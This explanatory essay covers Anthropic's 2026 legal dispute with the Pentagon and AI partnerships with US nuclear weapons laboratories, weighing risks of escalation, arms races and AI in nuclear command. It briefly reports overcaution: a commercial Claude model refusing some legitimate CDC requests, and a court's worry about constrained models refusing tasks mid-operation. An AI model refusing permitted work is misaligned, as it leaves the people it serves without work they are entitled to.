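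On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. He threatened to respond to a refusal either by designating the company a "supply chain risk", a label that allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier on security grounds, or by invoking the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused. On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified network.

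The order quickly affected NNSA, which had no part in the dispute. According to the court record, the agency went beyond the Energy Department's review of contracts by telling its teams to "pause work" that used Anthropic's AI and issuing stop-work orders to the company. Lin does not say which projects these covered, but they may have included the joint work on nuclear safety. In that case, Anthropic could have kept running the classifier on its own, but it would have lost the specialists who could test new models and update the list of indicators. The dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons may therefore have interrupted work against nuclear proliferation.

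On 26 March Lin blocked the ban while the case continued. Her *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) also covered actions the defendant agencies had taken in response to Trump's directive, but left them free to do anything they could lawfully have done before the directive. An agency could therefore still choose to stop working with Anthropic. By 6 April federal workers were hearing that they could log back in to Claude (Swift, 2026, *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction*). Whether NNSA resumed its testing does not appear to be public.

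Anthropic has since won one case and lost another. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She struck down one designation and, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), also blocked the government-wide ban. But Hegseth had designated Anthropic under a second law, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. The surviving designation lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own supply chain, but does not by itself prevent NNSA, which belongs to the Energy Department, from using or testing Claude.

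On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Who should set the limits?

The dispute suggests that a company's limits do not bind a determined government. The Pentagon could threaten Anthropic and turn to a competitor on the same day. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, warned that any replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026),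 from the technology industry association CCIA, similarly argues that the ruling turns a law against foreign espionage into a potential means of coercing suppliers.

This conclusion needs some qualification, because the government did not force Anthropic to drop its two restrictions and kept negotiating after the designation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said that his company's agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. But he added that the Pentagon already reflected these principles in law and policy. The principles may therefore restrict the Pentagon very little beyond the rules it has set for itself, which can change.

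The opposing view is that a private company should not set limits for an elected government. Anthropic accepted this in part. Amodei said that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and offered to help it move to another supplier. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose its own supplier, but the question in court was whether it could also punish the one it rejected.

The appeals court took the military's worry seriously, writing of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Lin had found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. The appeals judges replied that the Pentagon would need new versions, and that Anthropic's training shapes how each one behaves. A remote "kill switch" was never a realistic danger, but a model can refuse a task because of how its developer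 trained it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests until Anthropic helped fix the problem.

A senior official also complained that Anthropic's restrictions left too many grey areas for the Pentagon to negotiate every use separately. In Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*, Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, said this complaint could mean that surveillance really is impossible to define in the age of AI, or that officials want the prohibited uses and prefer not to say so. Asaro was talking about surveillance and conventional targeting, not the weapons laboratories. But OpenAI, which has promised to review use cases at Los Alamos, would face the same difficulty, since a calculation about an ageing warhead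 may also be useful for a new one.

The case for leaving limits to elected officials is strongest when those officials can check what the government is doing. Such checks did not work especially well in the Anthropic dispute. Hegseth had to notify congressional committees about the designation, but Lin found that the letters did not describe what milder measures Hegseth had considered. At the laboratories, members of Congress can ask about classified work that neighbours cannot see, and independent reviewers with clearances could examine it in more detail. The Arms Control Association has also called for reporting and audits, though its concern is AI in nuclear operations. OpenAI could publish the criteria for its review and the number of requests it has refused, neither of which would reveal how a weapon works.

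## Could the partnerships make escalation or an arms race more likely?

Critics describe three ways in which AI in nuclear institutions could raise the risk of war or an arms race. A hacker's attack on commercial AI inside a weapons laboratory might provoke an unusually harsh American response. Faster warhead work might lead rivals to build more weapons, and closer review at the laboratories would not control how other governments react. AI might also distort the decisions of the leaders who control nuclear forces. This last risk would be the most dangerous, but it has the weakest connection to the laboratory partnerships.

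### A theft that looks like nuclear spying

Jacob Wentz, a research intern at the think tank CSIS, writes that one danger of the partnerships is that American officials could mistake AI theft for reconnaissance of nuclear systems. Foreign governments have good reason to steal unreleased AI models, and FBI officials have warned that China is targeting American AI companies. The laboratories keep classified weapons systems on closed networks, but they often prepare data, run scientific models and work with partners on less restricted systems. If a company's AI work shares those systems, someone stealing the AI may also find information related to nuclear weapons. Officials who misread the theft could retaliate where they might otherwise have done little or nothing.

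Sandia already has a system of roughly this kind. *Efficiency first* (Buntz, 2025) reports that the laboratory runs its own version of the technology behind ChatGPT in a closed section of Microsoft's cloud. Employees use it for sensitive but unclassified work, and it has access to selected laboratory information. Someone who broke in to study the AI could also read a weapons laboratory's documents.

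The scenario seems less likely at Los Alamos, where Venado is on an isolated network. A thief who wants OpenAI's models can attack OpenAI instead, and the company has reported breaches by people looking for details of how it designs them. Wentz expects hackers to move to easier targets like this as the laboratories improve their defences. That would make theft easier but a dangerous misunderstanding less likely, because a break-in at a software company doesn't look much like an attack on the nuclear arsenal.

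The step from misunderstanding to escalation is the most speculative part of the argument. Wentz gives no example of a government that made this mistake, and a harsher response could mean anything from sanctions to military action. Wentz also thinks the prospect of retaliation may deter some hackers, so the partnerships could lead to fewer intrusions while making each one more dangerous.

Wentz wants the partnerships to continue with better security. He sees benefits in AI that finds problems in the stockpile early or detects intrusions as they happen. He asks Congress to renew a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats, and wants the government to treat leading AI companies as critical infrastructure. He would also keep the most sensitive data inside the laboratories when the government builds its planned cloud for sharing scientific data. Better information about threats might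 also help officials work out what an intruder was trying to do, making them less likely to misunderstand the intrusion.

### Would faster warhead work lead rivals to build more?

The partnerships could contribute to an arms race only if AI noticeably sped up warhead work and rivals responded with weapons they would not have built anyway. NNSA wants to speed up that work. In an April 2026 speech, the agency's administrator, Brandon Williams (2026), said that "the era of primarily emphasizing Stockpile Stewardship is over". He promised to accelerate every warhead programme and argued that competence in production is itself a signal to adversaries.

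David Beck, now NNSA's deputy administrator for defence programmes, told Congress in 2025 that the agency was using AI to maintain and modernise all the warheads in the stockpile, and that he expected AI to become "an indispensable tool" (The Washington Times, 2025). At Sandia, three engineers won NNSA funding to improve engineering workflows with AI, as part of a wider effort to deliver products faster. Sandia Lab News' *Early-career engineers leading an AI project for nuclear deterrence* (2026) describes their aims but not how much time the AI has saved.

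New warheads may also need new pits, the plutonium cores that start the nuclear explosion. NNSA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024) calls for at least 80 a year. Spaulding and Asplund (2026) object in the *Bulletin* article *The US government’s dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* that NNSA is accelerating production without an integrated estimate of its cost or schedule, and that the rush endangers workers and nearby communities.

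Spaulding and Asplund also doubt that the country needs so many pits. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2006 that most pits would last at least 100 years, and those in the stockpile are now about 37 to 48 years old. In a 2025 study, JASON again found no imminent risk from ageing. It still recommended that the country restore its ability to make pits, but with less urgency than in 2019. Spaulding and Asplund conclude that the study does not justify making 80 pits a year, "much less 205". They warn that putting new pits into new warhead designs would encourage an arms race. Their criticism is of the pit programme rather than any AI company's contract.

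The pit programme also shows why faster calculations may not quickly lead to more weapons. Los Alamos had to shut its plutonium facility for several years after a near miss in 2011, when staff mishandled plutonium rods for a photo shoot. Better warhead design software would not have prevented this. But some of the Genesis challenges concern plutonium processing and safety paperwork, so AI could eventually reduce delays in production as well as in design.

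It is harder to establish how rivals would react. *NNSA shifting to a “culture of urgency” and “production mindset”* (Salem, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Williams justified the urgency by saying that China and Russia had been building while earlier American governments neglected their arsenal. If China and Russia would have kept building anyway, AI at Los Alamos may change little. But if each government uses the others' weapons to justify its own, anything that makes American production look faster could add to the pressure to build.

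Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, said in a May 2026 interview (Mason 2026, in *Nuclear Security in the 21st Century*) that this pressure is harder to contain among three powers than between two. He said that two rivals can reach a stable balance once each has enough weapons to retaliate after a surprise attack, but with three, each may feel that it has to counter both of the others at once.

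As a simplified example, suppose that countries A, B and C each want as many weapons as the other two combined, so that A = B + C, B = A + C and C = A + B. Adding the equations gives A + B + C = 2(A + B + C), which is true only if nobody has any weapons. At any other level, at least one country wants to build more. Real governments need not follow this rule, and Mason thinks deterrence does not have to lead to endless escalation. He also says the modernisation programme has not increased the number of American weapons so far, but accepts that this may change now that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, has expired.

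Foreign governments can't inspect Venado to see how much AI is helping, so they have to judge from budgets, factories and public statements. The Energy Department's promises of much faster weapons development could therefore worry them even if the software helps little. AI could plausibly intensify a competition already under way, but there appears to be no public evidence that Russia or China has built a weapon in response to an AI company's work with the laboratories.

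### The Manhattan Project comparison

American officials have encouraged the idea of a race by comparing today's AI programmes with the Manhattan Project. Energy Secretary Chris Wright has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", and Sandia's director, Laura McGill, used a similar phrase with her staff. Williams also wants to revive the project's urgency, but for warhead production. The comparison therefore encourages haste in two areas the laboratories work on, AI and nuclear weapons.

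Gibbons argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (War on the Rocks, 2026) that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. One of her examples is a 2024 recommendation to Congress for a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. She wants the government to have space and time to deal with AI's dangers, and a race would make both harder to find. She does see some value in the analogy, because it draws attention to the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person, whether a president or the head of an AI company.

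Gibbons is writing about AI policy, not the laboratory contracts, but some people at Los Alamos share her unease about the comparison. Mike Lang, the head of the AI office there, told Vox that it was a mistake to treat AI as a weapon or its development as an arms race. He preferred to see the Manhattan Project as a model of scientists from different fields working towards one goal.

### Does laboratory work lead to AI in nuclear command and control?

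In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Daryl Kimball (2026) of the Arms Control Association is mainly concerned with how AI would affect leaders in a crisis. Kimball argues that it would leave them less time to think. Commanders might have to choose from a list of algorithm-generated responses and miss a more creative solution. They would also be prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment, and AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong.

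That is partly why Kimball thinks a human in the loop is not enough. He adds that governments have not agreed on what the principle means in practice or who would be accountable for breaking it. In a related warning quoted by the Arms Control Association, John Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, says that using AI to combine many sources into one picture of a conflict "may create false confidence".

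Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that even accurate AI could contribute to a disaster. They draw on a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults, who read about an imaginary war with Iran. American troops could win the war on the ground, but a nuclear strike on a major city would end it sooner and with no more American military deaths. Support for the strike was 31.6 per cent among respondents told that it would kill 100,000 civilians, and only slightly lower, at 27.6 per cent, among those told that it would kill 2 million.

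Slovic and Lin attribute this to psychic numbing, in which people's feelings do not keep pace with the number of victims. When respondents later saw both strikes side by side, support for killing 2 million people fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for using one of the two nuclear options rose to 40 per cent. The smaller strike seemed more acceptable next to the larger one. This matters for Kimball's concern about lists of options, because an AI system could influence a decision through the choices it presents even if all its casualty estimates were correct.

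The experiment tested ordinary people rather than presidents with military advisers, and it did not involve AI, so it is better evidence about human judgment than about any AI system. A reported incident in September 2026 is more relevant to military AI. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) treats it as a real danger that received too little attention. But Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) noted in early October that nobody had independently verified the account.

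These arguments are good reasons to be careful with AI in military systems, but they don't show that research at the weapons laboratories leads to its use in those systems. The most specific claim of a link comes from CSIS, where Wentz writes that Sandia is working on AI "killer apps" that would spot threats and help people make decisions within nuclear command and control. Wentz gives no source for this, and no public Sandia document appears to confirm it. In May 2025, McGill described two key AI efforts at Sandia, the internal chat tool and a search for new materials. Sandia could be doing the command and control work in secret, but one unsourced sentence is weak evidence that it is.

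Mason says that the laboratories have no part in decisions to use or deploy nuclear weapons, which belong to the military and ultimately the president. That doesn't rule out the laboratories' tools being used in command systems later, though the military has its own reasons to want AI there. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* reports that Air Force and Space Force officers have described using it to speed up decisions and make sure that orders arrive. They say that humans must remain in the loop or at least "on the loop", which usually means that a person supervises the system and can intervene, a weaker safeguard than requiring a person to authorise each step.

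If a commercial model enters nuclear command and control, it may well do so through the Pentagon. OpenAI's agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified network is separate from its work at Los Alamos, and neither is evidence that its models help run nuclear forces. The laboratories' closest documented link to command and control is the Genesis work on emergency response and forensics, which could affect what a president believes about an attack. Success in weapons research might also make officials more willing to trust AI in a crisis, but critics have not documented this. So far, they mostly discuss laboratory research and command systems together without showing how one affects the other.

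### How do the laboratories and other experts reply?

Herbert Lin, who wrote the *Bulletin* article with Paul Slovic, is much less alarmed by AI in weapons work generally. He told Scientific American that "AI is just another way of doing computers" and could therefore apply to everything in weapons. The two positions are compatible, because a leader who misreads AI output in a crisis can do far more harm than a scientist who uses AI to search old test records. Lin's comparison with computers is only partly reassuring, because MANIAC, a computer built at Los Alamos in the early 1950s, helped to develop the hydrogen bomb.

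Joshua Keating told Lawfare that several people at Los Alamos had assured him they were not building Skynet. Alex Scheinker, a physicist who uses AI to run the laboratory's particle accelerator, described AI to Vox as "just more math". But *Q&A with Jason Pruet* (Dickman, 2025) reports that Pruet, who then led the laboratory's AI office, had stopped seeing AI as merely a useful tool and saw it as a fundamental shift in how scientists make discoveries. The denials about Skynet also do not address the concern of Kimball, Slovic and Lin, who fear bad decisions by people who are still in charge.

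A better reply is that simulation helps the United States maintain a deterrent without explosive tests. In 2025 NNSA told Congress that its scientific tools were "foundational to our confidence in the nuclear deterrent", and that Livermore's El Capitan supercomputer was running full three-dimensional simulations of nuclear weapons. If the United States resumed testing, other countries might well follow, so AI that made simulations more reliable could remove one reason for an arms race. Mason adds that the laboratories check their computer models against experiments and would need to do the same with AI.

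The same confidence could also make it easier to introduce new warheads. Mason says stockpile stewardship was originally designed to involve no new weapons, but the United States is now designing the W93, a new warhead for submarine-launched missiles. Better simulation may therefore reduce the pressure to test weapons but also allow more freedom to build new ones. Which effect matters more depends largely on what the government asks the laboratories to do.

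World Peace Foundation's *Is Superintelligent AI Already Waging World War X?* quotes an argument by Zachary Burdette and colleagues that decisions to start wars "are fundamentally about politics, not technology". This is a fair objection to predictions that AI will start a war by itself, but it is less effective against Slovic and Lin's argument that AI could make a bad political decision more likely.

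### What do the critics propose?

*Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that more than 200 people, including AI specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, attended the July 2026 assembly that produced the Rome Declaration. The participants demanded a treaty to prohibit the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. The *Rome Declaration* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026) also states that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch. It calls on nuclear states to look for weaknesses that AI could exploit, lower the alert levels of their forces and give leaders more time to decide.

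The treaty proposal leaves a lot to negotiate because the participants did not define "reckless". A government could support a ban while insisting that its own systems were not reckless. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, whom Clarke quotes, called the declaration a useful starting point, but said that governments still had to turn it into rules and developers had to make relevant systems transparent.

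Pruet's presence on a panel with Kimball shows how closely the companies and laboratories are connected. Before he led the AI office at Los Alamos, Pruet headed a computational nuclear physics group at Livermore, directed NNSA's Office of Engineering and ran an intelligence branch that studied foreign weapons programmes, according to the Council on Competitiveness' *Dr. Jason Pruet*. *AI National Defense Strategy* (Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues, 2024), an AI strategy for NNSA's stockpile programme, lists him among its authors and contributors. According to an online profile, *Jason Pruet*, he moved to OpenAI's Mission Alignment team in 2025, the year the company and Los Alamos announced their agreement. This background makes him unusually qualified to discuss both AI and nuclear weapons, but hardly a detached judge of the partnership. It does not show that OpenAI has a role in nuclear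 command and control.

Kimball's proposals are more specific than the declaration. He wants the major nuclear-armed states to commit formally, ideally in a binding agreement, to keep effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. He also wants them to discuss automatic "firebreaks" that stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation, and to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. Military officials would have to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations and how they limit the risks, and independent auditors would check their practices.

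Almost all of this concerns governments' command systems. Neither Kimball's audits nor the treaty proposed in Rome would cover a scientist at Los Alamos who uses OpenAI's model to study or design a warhead. The declaration asks AI developers to publish the principles that guide their models and accept liability if the models don't follow them, but it sets no conditions for work at weapons laboratories. Its call to halt the expansion of nuclear arsenals could affect that work more, by reducing the number of new weapons governments ask the laboratories to design.
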